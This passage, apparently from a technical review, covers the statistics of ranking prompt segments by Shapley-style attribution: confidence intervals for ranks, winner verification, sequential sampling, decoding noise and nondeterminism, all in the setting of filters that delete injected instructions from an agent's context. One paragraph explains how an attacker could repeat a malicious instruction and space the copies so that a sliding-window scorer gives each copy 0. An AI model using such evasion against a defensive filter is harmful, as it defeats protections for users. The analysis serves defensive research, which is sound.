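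Testing many pairs adds to the problem. Twenty segments form 190 pairs. If all 20 had the same true score and the software tested every pair at the 5% level, it would find at least one false difference more than 90% of the time. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false conclusion in a set of tests.

### Intervals for ranks

*Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) calculates confidence intervals for the ranks themselves. It studies global scores, which average a feature's importance over many inputs. In its model of bicycle rentals, two features often swapped places when scores were averaged over samples of only 50 observations. Across 1,000 of these samples, one ranking appeared in 69% and another in 29%.

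Their method compares every pair of features in both directions, using a paired t-test on their scores. It corrects the p-values for the number of tests, then counts the differences that remain significant to find an interval for each feature's rank. If one of ten features scores significantly below one other and significantly above six, its rank is between 2 and 4. With 95% confidence, all the intervals simultaneously contain the true ranks, so a user can choose features after seeing the results. To find the top K, the user takes every feature whose interval reaches the top K. This set contains the whole true top K with at least 95% probability, but it may have more than K members.

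The correction makes differences much harder to confirm. One option is Holm's procedure, which compares the smallest p-value with the error rate divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the error rate divided by one less than that number, and so on. With 20 segments there are 380 one-sided tests, so the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/380, or about 0.00013. At most one direction of each pair can be significant, so even the last difference must have a p-value below 0.05/191. That requires a gap of about 3.5 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single two-sided test, and therefore about three times as many samples.

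In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the intervals contained all the true ranks almost 100% of the time, although the target was 90%. They acknowledge that the method is too conservative. A simpler approach, which reranks bootstrap samples and reports the range of ranks, did not reach the target in all conditions.

The method also suits prompts because it needs only a table with one row of scores per repetition. Each row could hold the segments' contributions from one random order, and the paired test would then account for the correlation between contributions from the same order.

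### Testing the winner

A user who only wants to know whether the top segment is really the best can avoid most of this burden. *Rank Verification for Exponential Families* (Hung and Fithian, 2016) showed that, under mild conditions, an ordinary two-sided test between the winner and the runner-up is enough, however many other candidates there are. For normally distributed scores, this requires equal standard errors. The test remains valid with more candidates because adding them also raises the runner-up's score. If all true scores are equal, the winner leads by 1.13 standard errors on average with two candidates, but only by 0.54 with ten.

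The two sentences from the TokenSHAP section scored 0.12 and 0.08, and the difference between the scores had a standard error of 0.04. If they are the top two, the p-value is 0.32, so the data do not show which one ranks first.

The shortcut fails when some scores are much noisier than others. Suppose segments A, B and C score 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20, with standard errors of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10. A is clearly above B, but C's true score could easily be 0.35. *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025) gives an example with five candidates in which testing only the runner-up at the 5% level picks a false winner at least 34.4% of the time.

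Their own test compares the winner with every other candidate. Let $x_1 > x_2 > \dots > x_n$ be the observed scores in order, with standard errors $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n$. For each rival $j$, the p-value is

$$p_{1j} = \frac{1-\Phi(z_{1j})}{1-\Phi\bigl((\eta_{1j}-\mu_{1j})/\tau_{1j}\bigr)}, \qquad z_{1j} = \frac{x_1-x_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\mu_{1j}$ is the average of $x_1$ and $x_j$, weighted toward the more precise score. The term $\eta_{1j}$ is the larger of $\mu_{1j}$ and the highest score among the remaining segments, and $\tau_{1j} = \sigma_1^2/\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_j^2}$.

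The numerator is the probability of a lead this large if segments 1 and $j$ had equal true scores. The denominator is the probability that segment 1 would score above $\eta_{1j}$, which it had to do to win. Dividing by it raises the p-value to account for the software testing this segment only because it won. When segment $j$ is the runner-up, the denominator is always one half, which gives the ordinary two-sided p-value.

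The software confirms the winner only if the largest of these p-values is below the error rate $\alpha$. In the example, the p-value is about 0.00002 for A against B but 0.32 for A against C, so the software does not confirm A.

The test needs no further correction. If the winner is not truly the best, at least one rival has an equal or higher true score, and the test against that rival wrongly succeeds at most 5% of the time when $\alpha$ is 0.05. Requiring success against the other rivals as well can only make a false confirmation less likely. In simulations with 10,000 draws, error rates almost never exceeded the limit and were often close to it, so the test loses little power.

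Scores based on a few contributions of 0 or 1, as in the payment email, will often tie exactly. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) shows that Hung and Fithian's test can exceed its stated error rate when it breaks a tie for first place at random, and gives a corrected version.

### The top K ranks and the top K set

Goldwasser and Hooker apply the winner test to feature attribution. To check several ranks, they test the top feature against everything below it, then do the same for the second, and continue until a test fails. The number of tests passed is the number of top ranks that the data support.

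In an earlier example, four sentences scored 0.90, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.05. If each score has a standard error of 0.03, the test easily confirms that the first sentence ranks highest. The second leads the third by only 0.02, which gives a p-value of 0.64, so the procedure stops after one rank. Testing one rank at a time needs no correction for multiple tests either. If the top two are in the wrong order, every longer ranking is wrong too, so the procedure can report a false ranking only if the first wrong rank passes the test.

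The order of the top K segments does not matter if a filter deletes all of them, so Goldwasser and Hooker compare each of the K segments only with each segment outside the group and require every test to succeed. In the example, the top three pass because the third score, 0.39, is far above the fourth, 0.05. The top two fail, with the same p-value of 0.64. The tests therefore give good evidence for deleting one sentence or three, but not for deleting exactly two.

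The user must choose K before seeing the scores. Trying several values and keeping one that passes would bring back the problem of selecting a result because it looks good.

The error rate also does not give the probability that a confirmed order is right. If 1,000 prompts each had two segments nearly tied for first place, a test with a 5% error rate would confirm a winner in about 50 of them, and around half of those winners would be wrong. The level of confidence required before a filter acts should depend on how harmful its mistakes would be.

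### Sampling until a test succeeds

As with S-LIME, collecting more samples and retesting after each failure until the test succeeds raises the error rate. When no difference exists, an ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated at ten equally spaced points, gives a false positive about 19% of the time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that with unlimited samples the error rate can reach 100%.

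*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect, and tested the results after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while a method designed for continuous checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

Goldwasser and Hooker propose two ways to keep sampling, SPRT-SHAP and StableSHAP. SPRT-SHAP uses the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. The software draws a batch of samples and calculates a ratio $T$, which compares how well the data fit a real lead with how well they fit a tie. It confirms the lead if $T$ is at least $(1-\beta)/\alpha$, where $\beta$ is the accepted rate of missed differences, and otherwise draws another batch. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the threshold is 8.

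For the winner and the runner-up, their formula reduces to

$$T = \frac{e^{z^2/2}}{2\,\Phi(z)}$$

where $z$ is the lead divided by its standard error. $T$ reaches 8 when $z$ is about 2.35, while the ordinary test needs only 1.645. SPRT-SHAP therefore needs about twice as many samples to confirm the same lead.

The formula also shows that the error guarantee is weaker than Goldwasser and Hooker state. Wald's guarantee applies when both hypotheses are fixed in advance, but SPRT-SHAP uses the observed lead as one of them. A threshold of 8 is then equivalent to requiring an ordinary p-value below about 0.019. This cutoff is strict, but it is fixed, so with unlimited sampling two segments with equal true scores would eventually pass it by chance. The error rate for such a pair would exceed 10% after roughly 15 equally spaced checks, and the experiments allowed up to 50. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest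 using methods from clinical trials, which set the threshold according to the planned number of checks, to increase statistical power. These methods would also control the error rate.

StableSHAP keeps the ordinary p-values. When a test cannot establish which of two segments has the higher score, StableSHAP discards all the samples for both, estimates how many it needs, draws new ones and tests again. It keeps the samples for the other segments, which saves work only when each segment has its own samples. KernelSHAP calculates all scores from the same coalitions, so StableSHAP would have to discard all of them. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore use SPRT-SHAP for KernelSHAP.

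New samples make each test independent of the earlier ones, but each retry is another chance of a false confirmation. If two segments have equal true scores and $\alpha$ is 0.1, three rounds produce a false confirmation 27% of the time. StableSHAP's limit on samples keeps the number of rounds down but does not remove the problem. A simple remedy is to divide $\alpha$ among the rounds, for example by starting at 0.05 and halving it each round. The total then stays below 0.1.

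### How many samples StableSHAP needs

To separate segments $i$ and $j$, StableSHAP estimates that each needs

$$n' = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2 (s_i^2+s_j^2)$$

samples, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of single contributions. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $z_{1-\alpha/2}$ is 1.645. If both standard deviations are 0.2, a gap of 0.05 requires $(1.645/0.05)^2 \times 0.08$, or about 87 samples per segment. A gap of 0.02 requires about 542. Each sample takes two model runs, so separating the closer pair would take 2,168 runs.

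These numbers are on the low side because a new test at this sample size would succeed only about half the time, as in the TokenSHAP example. An 80% chance of success requires about 198 samples per segment for the gap of 0.05 and 1,237 for the gap of 0.02. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest adding a margin of, for example, 10%, which is much smaller than the increase needed for an 80% chance.

Goldwasser and Hooker also offer a version that gives noisier segments more samples, in proportion to their variance. For a single pair, this changes how the samples are divided but not the total. With standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1 and a gap of 0.05, both versions need about 217 samples in total. They leave the best division as an open problem, but for one pair the standard answer is to divide the samples in proportion to the standard deviations, which reduces the total to about 174.

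### What the experiments found

Goldwasser and Hooker tested their methods on five tabular datasets with 12 to 30 features each, covering income, bank marketing, credit and two kinds of breast cancer data. They explained 30 inputs from each dataset, ran every method 50 times per input, and took the most common ranking as correct. A run counted as an error if it confirmed a different ranking or set, and a run that confirmed nothing counted as error-free. The table shows the highest error rate for any input, across all datasets and both kinds of test.

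| Error limit | Single test on finished scores | StableSHAP | SPRT-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | not tested | not tested |
| 10% | 8% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 12% | 20% | 8% |

No method exceeded its limit. The evidence is strongest for the single test. If its true error rate were 5% on every input, the worst of 30 inputs would typically show about 12% over 50 runs. The observed maximum was 4%, so the true rate was usually well below 5%.

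For StableSHAP and SPRT-SHAP, the table includes only inputs on which the method confirmed a result in at least 90% of runs. This leaves out most inputs with nearly tied features, where repeated testing is most likely to cause errors. The results therefore do not settle whether the two methods keep errors within their limits on close rankings.

SPRT-SHAP also often failed to finish. Even with up to 50,000 samples, it ordered the top five features in only one of ten combinations of dataset and error limit. StableSHAP ordered them in all ten, with at most 10,000 samples per feature, and it used fewer samples on easy cases. For one input from the income data, the top feature needed only the initial 100 samples. Ordinary Shapley sampling, given the same total number of samples spread evenly over the features, made more ranking errors in every setting.

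On the German Credit dataset, which has 20 features, the single test could not confirm even the top feature for over a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. The median number of confirmed ranks was one, rising to two at the 20% level. Neuhof and Benjamini's method tended to confirm fewer. Each run used 2,088 sampled coalitions, roughly the default in the standard SHAP software. A filter that deleted the top-ranked feature after that much sampling would still, for many inputs, be acting without statistical confirmation that it had picked the right one.

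### Correlated scores and language models

The tests assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed, with known standard errors. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) object in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* that these conditions rarely hold in practice. The scores are independent if the software samples separately for each segment, but not if it uses each random order for all segments, which takes less computation. In the payment email, ignoring the resulting correlation would raise the error rate of a two-sided comparison from the intended 5% to about 11%.

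KernelSHAP's scores are correlated too, yet its error rates stayed within the limits in the experiments. Goldwasser and Hooker considered a test that allows for correlation, but it requires an assumption they find at least as doubtful as independence.

These experiments used only small classifiers with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, so thousands of evaluations took very little compute. With a language model, each evaluation may require generating a whole answer, and the answer can differ from run to run. Goldwasser and Hooker also ranked features by absolute value. A security filter would usually need to keep the sign, because a sentence that strongly discourages a harmful action can have as large an absolute score as one that causes it.

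Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, give a guarantee for ranking sentences in a language model's context. They avoid the cost of running the language model by training a small neural network to predict the value of each coalition. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the software averages $M$ random orders of $n$ sentences, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every estimated score is within

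$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}} + 2\epsilon$$

of the true one, where $\epsilon$ is the network's largest error on any coalition. More sampling reduces the first term but not the second.

This bound needs no normal approximation, but it is very wide. With ten sentences, 95% confidence and the 50 orders used in the paper, the first term alone is 0.49. Guaranteeing the right top K when the scores on either side of the cutoff differ by 0.05 would take about 19,000 orders, even if the network were perfect.

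Another option is to return a larger set when scores are close. The method in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) always returns the observed top K, plus any items it cannot safely separate from them. This could suit a filter for which missing a harmful segment is much worse than deleting a harmless one.

### Rank correlation and top K overlap

Researchers often measure a ranking's stability by running the method twice and comparing the two rankings. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) uses three common measures. Spearman's $\rho$ is the correlation between the segments' positions in the two rankings. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that appear in the same order minus the share that appear in opposite orders. Both are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Top K overlap is the number of segments in both top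 K lists, divided by K.

The two correlations can be very high even when a filter's decision changes. If two rankings of 20 segments differ only by a swap of the fifth and sixth, $\rho$ is 0.998 and $\tau$ is 0.989, but a filter that deletes the top five would delete one different segment. The top five overlap is 0.8, which shows the change more clearly. The correlations can also be low for harmless reasons, such as many irrelevant segments changing places near the bottom.

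Overlap also depends on prompt length. Two random rankings of 40 tokens share half of their top 20 on average, but with 400 tokens they share a twentieth. An overlap of 0.75 is therefore much closer to chance for a short prompt.

None of these measures limits the probability that a ranking is wrong, because two runs with the same flaw can agree perfectly. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) attributes a language model's uncertainty to the tokens of its prompt, and shows in controlled examples that rankings can be stable even when the scores are inaccurate. For instance, with enough samples, an estimator that produces Banzhaf values will give almost the same ranking every time, even where the Shapley values would put a different segment first.

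## llmSHAP: randomness in the model's answers

Evaluating every coalition eliminates sampling error, but the scores may still change between runs because the model's answers vary. Naudot and colleagues designed llmSHAP around this problem. They compare four ways of calculating the scores and ask which properties of the Shapley value each one keeps.

### How a coalition's value becomes random

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

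$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature, and lowering it raises the probability of the most likely token. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At 0.2, the ratio between them rises from 7:3 to about 69:1, so the more likely token has a probability of 0.986. Top-p sampling also limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold $p$. With a threshold of 0.9, both tokens would stay in the draw at temperature 1, but only the more likely one would at temperature 0.2.

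Small chances add up over a long answer. Without top-p sampling, an answer with ten such choices at temperature 0.2 differs from the most likely wording about 13% of the time. One different token can also change everything after it, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it.

The value of a coalition is therefore a random variable. A single answer generated from coalition $S$ gives the value $\mu(S) + \varepsilon$, where $\mu(S)$ is the average value over infinitely many answers and $\varepsilon$ is the decoding noise in that single answer.

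### Four variants and three axioms

The first variant calculates Shapley values by running the model again every time a coalition appears in the formula. The cached variant runs the model once per coalition and reuses the stored value. The sliding-window variant calculates Shapley values among a few neighbouring segments, such as the first three, while all other segments stay in the prompt. It then moves the window along by one segment, repeats the calculation, and averages each segment's scores over the windows that contain it. The fourth variant, leave-one-out, is the same as a sliding window of one segment.

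Naudot and colleagues check these variants against three axioms. Efficiency means the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the value of the full prompt minus the value of an empty one. Symmetry means two segments with equal contributions to every coalition get equal scores. The null player axiom means a segment that never changes the value gets a score of 0.

| Variant | Model runs for 10 segments | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
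|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws | 10,240 | no | yes | yes |
| Cached answers | 1,024 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sliding window of 3 | at most 64 | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | no | yes | yes |

The axioms protect a filter less than the table suggests, because they apply to the measured values, noise included. An irrelevant sentence gets a score of 0 only if the measured value stays exactly the same every time the software adds it, which almost never happens with random answers. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry and null player results are conditional in this way.

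An attacker could exploit the sliding window by repeating a malicious instruction. Suppose a prompt has three segments, the first two are copies of the instruction, and either copy triggers the action. With a window of two, each copy scores 0.5 in the first window. In the second window, the first copy is always present, so the second copy scores 0. The identical copies therefore get different final scores, 0.5 and 0.25. If the attacker puts the harmless segment between the copies, no window contains both, so each copy is scored with the other always present and gets 0.

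Naudot and colleagues prove the same failure with a four-segment example. They print scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, but their algorithm actually gives 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Both sets of scores violate symmetry and efficiency.

### Why fresh draws break the total

With two segments, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

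$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\bigr]$$

When the two are added, $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If each is a single fixed number, its two appearances cancel, leaving $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\emptyset)$.

With fresh draws, the two occurrences can have different values. Let $v(\emptyset) = 0.2$, $v(\{2\}) = 0.4$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$, and suppose the first segment alone gives 0.7 on one run and 0.6 on the next. The scores are then 0.55 and 0.30, which add up to 0.85 instead of 0.80. Reusing a cached 0.7 would give 0.55 and 0.25, which add up to the correct 0.80.

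The discrepancy averages out to zero over many repetitions. It matters to a filter that treats scores as shares, for example by deleting any sentence responsible for more than half of the total, but not to one that only deletes the top-scoring segments. Naudot and colleagues point out that averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise but does not restore efficiency if the software draws new answers each time. If it stores the averages and reuses them, the scores add up again.

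### The symptom experiment

To compare the variants, Naudot and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini lists of 4 to 10 symptoms from a public dataset and asked which disease the patient most likely had. They treated each symptom as one segment, set the temperature to 0.2, and compared answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. They treated the scores from fresh draws as the "gold standard" and measured how closely the other variants' scores matched them, again by cosine similarity.

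As the number of symptoms grew, cached scores matched most consistently, leave-one-out scores fluctuated, and scores from a window of three fell in between. Running time rose exponentially for the fresh and cached variants and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the sliding window. A smaller window did not make the match proportionally worse, so Naudot and colleagues consider it a reasonable compromise.

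The experiment covers one model and one kind of prompt, and llmSHAP presents it mainly as an illustration of the theory. The experiment's biggest limitation is that its gold standard contains as much decoding noise as the cached scores, so a cached score that differs from the gold standard may be closer to the truth. Running the gold standard twice and comparing the results would have shown how much disagreement comes from noise alone, but llmSHAP does not report this comparison.

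### Why cached scores are not more accurate

Caching reuses whichever answers the model happened to give. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) describes the same situation for random datasets, where each draw defines a separate game with its own Shapley values. A cached calculation can find the exact Shapley values of one such game, but another set of answers would have produced different values.

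The remaining error is easy to calculate if the noise in each coalition's value is independent and has variance $\sigma^2$. Each coalition enters a segment's score once, multiplied by its Shapley weight, so the variance of the score is the sum of the squared weights times $\sigma^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k}}$$

For four segments, this equals $\sigma^2/3$. If each of the 16 values has noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of each score is $0.15/\sqrt3$, or about 0.087, even though the software has evaluated every coalition. A harmless sentence with an expected score of 0.15 would then score above a cutoff of 0.20 about 28% of the time.

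Fresh draws have the same standard error as cached answers but need 64 runs instead of 16. Using those 64 runs to store the average of four answers for each coalition would halve the standard error to 0.043. When a filter compares two segments, caching also slightly reduces the standard error of the difference, from 0.122 to 0.112, because some of the noise is common to both scores and cancels.

The same noise limits how closely a method could be expected to match the gold standard in the symptom experiment. If four symptoms had expected scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the noise were as large as in this example, even a method that returned exactly those scores would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.91 with the gold standard.

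A cache can also make confidence intervals far too narrow. Suppose the software samples 1,000 random orders of four segments, with a standard deviation of 0.2 per contribution. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.006. But four segments form only 16 coalitions, so the software keeps reusing the same stored answers, and sampling more orders does not reduce their noise of 0.087. *MeClear* (2026), a method for choosing which memories to clear from an AI agent, states that its error analysis holds the measured values fixed and covers only the error from sampling orders.

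Naudot and colleagues warn that cached scores may make the model look less random than it is. The simplest check is to empty the cache, repeat the whole calculation and see how much the scores change.

### More coalitions or more answers

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, the software has to choose between trying new ones and repeating old ones. Suppose it samples $m$ coalitions, and for each one draws $r$ answers with the segment and $r$ without it. The variance of the score has two parts:

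$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi_i) = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{mr}$$

Here $\sigma_C^2$ measures how much the segment's true contribution varies between coalitions, and $\sigma_D^2$ is the decoding variance of one measured contribution. Each contribution is a difference between two answers, so $\sigma_D^2 = 2\sigma^2$ if the noise in the two answers is independent.

The total number of runs is $2mr$. For a fixed total, the decoding part is constant, but the coalition part shrinks as $m$ grows. The best choice is therefore one answer per prompt and as many coalitions as possible. The table shows three ways to divide 200 runs when $\sigma_C = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.15$.

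| Coalitions | Answers per prompt | Error from coalitions | Error from decoding | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.021 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.067 |

Twenty coalitions with one answer per prompt would take only 40 runs and still do slightly better than the last row.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the noise in test results the same way, into variation between questions and variation between a model's answers to the same question. In comparisons between models on the MATH500 test, the choice of questions typically produced less than half as much standard error as the varying answers, so repeating questions helped a great deal. Unlike a test, which has a limited set of questions, attribution software can usually draw more coalitions.

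Repeated answers are still useful in some cases. If reading a long prompt costs much more than writing an answer, it makes sense to draw several answers each time. The best number is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{read}}}{c_{\text{write}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_D^2}{\sigma_C^2}}$$

where $c_{\text{read}}$ and $c_{\text{write}}$ are the two costs. If reading costs eight times as much as writing, the variances in the table give three answers per prompt.

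Measuring decoding noise separately also requires a few repeats. If two answers to the same prompt have values of 0.62 and 0.80, half the squared difference, 0.016, is a rough estimate of $\sigma^2$. Averaging such estimates over several dozen prompts gives a much more reliable one. An ordinary confidence interval does not need this step if every contribution uses new answers, because the observed spread already includes both kinds of variation.

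Once the software has evaluated every coalition, only repeated runs can reduce the error, and some reduce it far more than others. With ten segments, 86% of the noise in each score comes from the values of four coalitions, which are the empty prompt, the segment alone, the full prompt and the full prompt without that segment. Across all ten segments, only 22 of the 1,024 coalitions are of these kinds. Drawing ten answers instead of one for each of the 22 would add 19% to the number of runs and cut the standard error from 0.032 to 0.015, if every value has a noise of 0.15.

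Grouping similar segments can also free up runs. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) score the eight product reviews behind an AI-written summary. Calculating the scores exactly takes 255 summaries, one for each combination of reviews. Their method uses embeddings to group similar reviews, calculates Shapley values for the groups and divides each group's value equally among its members. If the eight reviews formed four groups, there would be only 15 combinations, and the same 255 runs would allow 17 answers to each. Equal division is risky for a security filter because a malicious sentence would share its score with harmless sentences that resemble it.

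None of these repeats corrects for an unusual original answer. llmSHAP compares every coalition with a single answer to the full prompt, and that answer is also a random draw. To average out this noise, the software would have to repeat the calculation with several original answers.

### Why temperature 0 is not a complete solution

The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the token with the highest logit (greedy decoding) and should therefore give the same answer every time. Naudot and colleagues also ran their experiment at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, and they put "deterministic" in quotation marks when describing it.

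Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the cause to the way computers add numbers. Floating-point arithmetic rounds after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because rounding loses the 0.1. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

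Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of addition changes mainly because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user cannot control. Attribution software may itself change the batch size by sending hundreds of coalitions at once. Engineers often blame the parallel processors in a graphics chip (GPU), which may finish in a different order each time, but the lab got identical results when it repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU.

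*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these tiny rounding differences can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal logits. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". In a smaller test, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt alone and in batches of different sizes. The answer changed at the 58th token in a batch of 8 but not at all in batches of 32 or 128, so a larger batch does not always change the answer.

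Hardware can also change a model's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Results varied substantially in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but hardly at all in the more precise 32-bit format. Two identical requests can therefore get different answers if a provider routes them to different kinds of machines. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) mention, as a problem for auditors, that some providers may also substitute a cheaper or less precise version of a model.

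A fixed seed does not help with any of this, because it controls only the random draws, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. Software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size does work. With such software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But it was slower. In a separate test, 1,000 shorter answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. People who run their own models can use such software, but customers of a commercial service depend on the provider to offer it.

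Repeatable answers can still give misleading scores. Suppose the value is 1 if an assistant makes a payment and 0 otherwise, and the decision depends on a single token. Deleting a harmless sentence lowers the probability of the payment from 0.51 to 0.49. At temperature 0, the assistant no longer makes the payment, so the sentence gets a leave-one-out score of 1. At temperature 1, its expected score is only 0.02. If the assistant normally runs at temperature 1, a filter that computes its scores at temperature 0 would delete a sentence that makes almost no difference.

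The same randomness affects agents' tool calls, so a defence like AttriGuard, which blocks calls that the agent does not repeat, can block a harmless call by chance.

### Scoring a fixed output

The software can avoid most decoding noise by not generating new answers. It keeps the original output $y$ and calculates how likely the model would be to write it after each shortened prompt:

$$v(S) = \log P(y \mid S) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid S, y_{<t})$$

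The model processes $y$ as if it had just generated it and calculates the probability of each token $y_t$ given the tokens before it, without random sampling. ContextCite and CausalArmor both score outputs this way.

A single direct reading of a tool call's probability can replace thousands of sampled answers. If the probability is 0.5, estimating it from samples with a standard error of 0.01 would take 2,500 answers. The temperature still has to match the one in actual use, because changing it changes the probabilities and can change the scores. In the earlier example, a token with a probability of 0.7 at temperature 1 has a probability of 0.986 at temperature 0.2.

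In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested how much decoding settings affect attribution. Their method scores each input token by its effect on the model's probabilities for one target token. It combines the model's attention, the curvature of the target's log-probability, and the change in predicted probabilities from masking the input token. The researchers tried three temperatures from 0.2 to 0.9, three top-p thresholds, three limits on the number of candidate tokens and two repetition penalties, with three random seeds.

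Across four models, HETA's results on three quality measures changed by at most 0.9%. The results of nine other methods changed by 2.1% to 5.2%, including 2.4% to 4.9% for ContextCite. Pramanik and colleagues credit HETA's design, partly because it measures changes in probabilities instead of relying on single sampled answers. Avoiding sampled answers cannot be the whole explanation, because integrated gradients and attention rollout, two of the nine, do not need them either, and their results changed by up to 4.6%. Some of the variation may come from different settings producing different target text.

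These figures are also changes in averages over many prompts. If a new temperature moved a harmful token from first to third place in one prompt and from third to first in another, the average might stay the same. A filter acts on one prompt at a time, so a test for that use would have to measure how often the top-ranked tokens change.

Fixing the output also means the scores explain only that output. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) examined one response per prompt and model. When they used top-p sampling, they prompted the model 500 times and kept the most frequent response. This avoids choosing a rare response by accident, but a less frequent response could depend on different parts of the prompt. Explaining only one output is often acceptable for a security filter, because the filter has to decide about one tool call that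 the agent has already proposed.

Exact wording is a bigger problem for free text than for tool calls, which have a stricter format and leave less room for paraphrase. Removing a sentence from the input might lead the model to give the same answer in different words. The original wording then becomes much less likely, so the sentence gets a high score even though it did not affect the answer's meaning.

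Rounding differences also remain. Shilpika and colleagues note that log-probabilities can change between runs on a GPU even when the text stays the same, and they used slower, deterministic settings to prevent this. Fu and colleagues measured this variation by running prompts 50 times on four models and four types of chip. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and almost vanished near 0 and 1.

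Log-probabilities don't follow that pattern. Fu and colleagues found that logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities. For a token with probability $p$, a small error $\delta$ in its logit changes its probability by about $p(1-p)\delta$, but its log-probability by about $(1-p)\delta$. If $p$ is 0.01, a logit error of 0.02 changes the probability by about 0.0002 and the log-probability by almost 0.02. This matters for attribution because removing an important segment makes the original output unlikely.

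The errors are still small compared with most decoding noise. If each token in a 50-token tool call had an independent error of 0.02, the total would have a standard error of about 0.14. CausalArmor divides the total by the number of tokens, which reduces the standard error to 0.003. The shifts that Ahad and colleagues measured with their version of CausalArmor's score averaged about 1, so errors of this size would matter only for scores very close to the cutoff.

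Log-probability scoring is also not always available. Shilpika and colleagues note that the probabilities are easy to get when a model runs locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Software that receives only the text of the answers still has to sample them and turn each one into a number.

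## MExGen: how the choice of embedding changes the ranking

A scoring function turns the text of an answer into a number, usually by comparing it with the answer to the full prompt. Two scoring functions can produce different rankings of the same segments, even if they score the same answers.

MExGen (Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models) is an attribution method that works with any scoring function. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) used it to compare six scoring functions in their paper of the same name.

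### What the scoring functions measure

The simplest scoring functions count shared words, as TokenSHAP does with its weighted word counts. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a version that uses the share of the new answer's words that also appear in the original. If the original answer is "Yes, but check the sender first" and the new one is only "Yes", the overlap is complete, so the sentence that prompted the warning would score 0.

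MExGen's six scoring functions use language models of various kinds:

| Name | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sim | Cosine similarity between two embeddings, one for each whole answer |
| BERT | BERTScore, which embeds every token in its context and matches similar tokens across the two answers |
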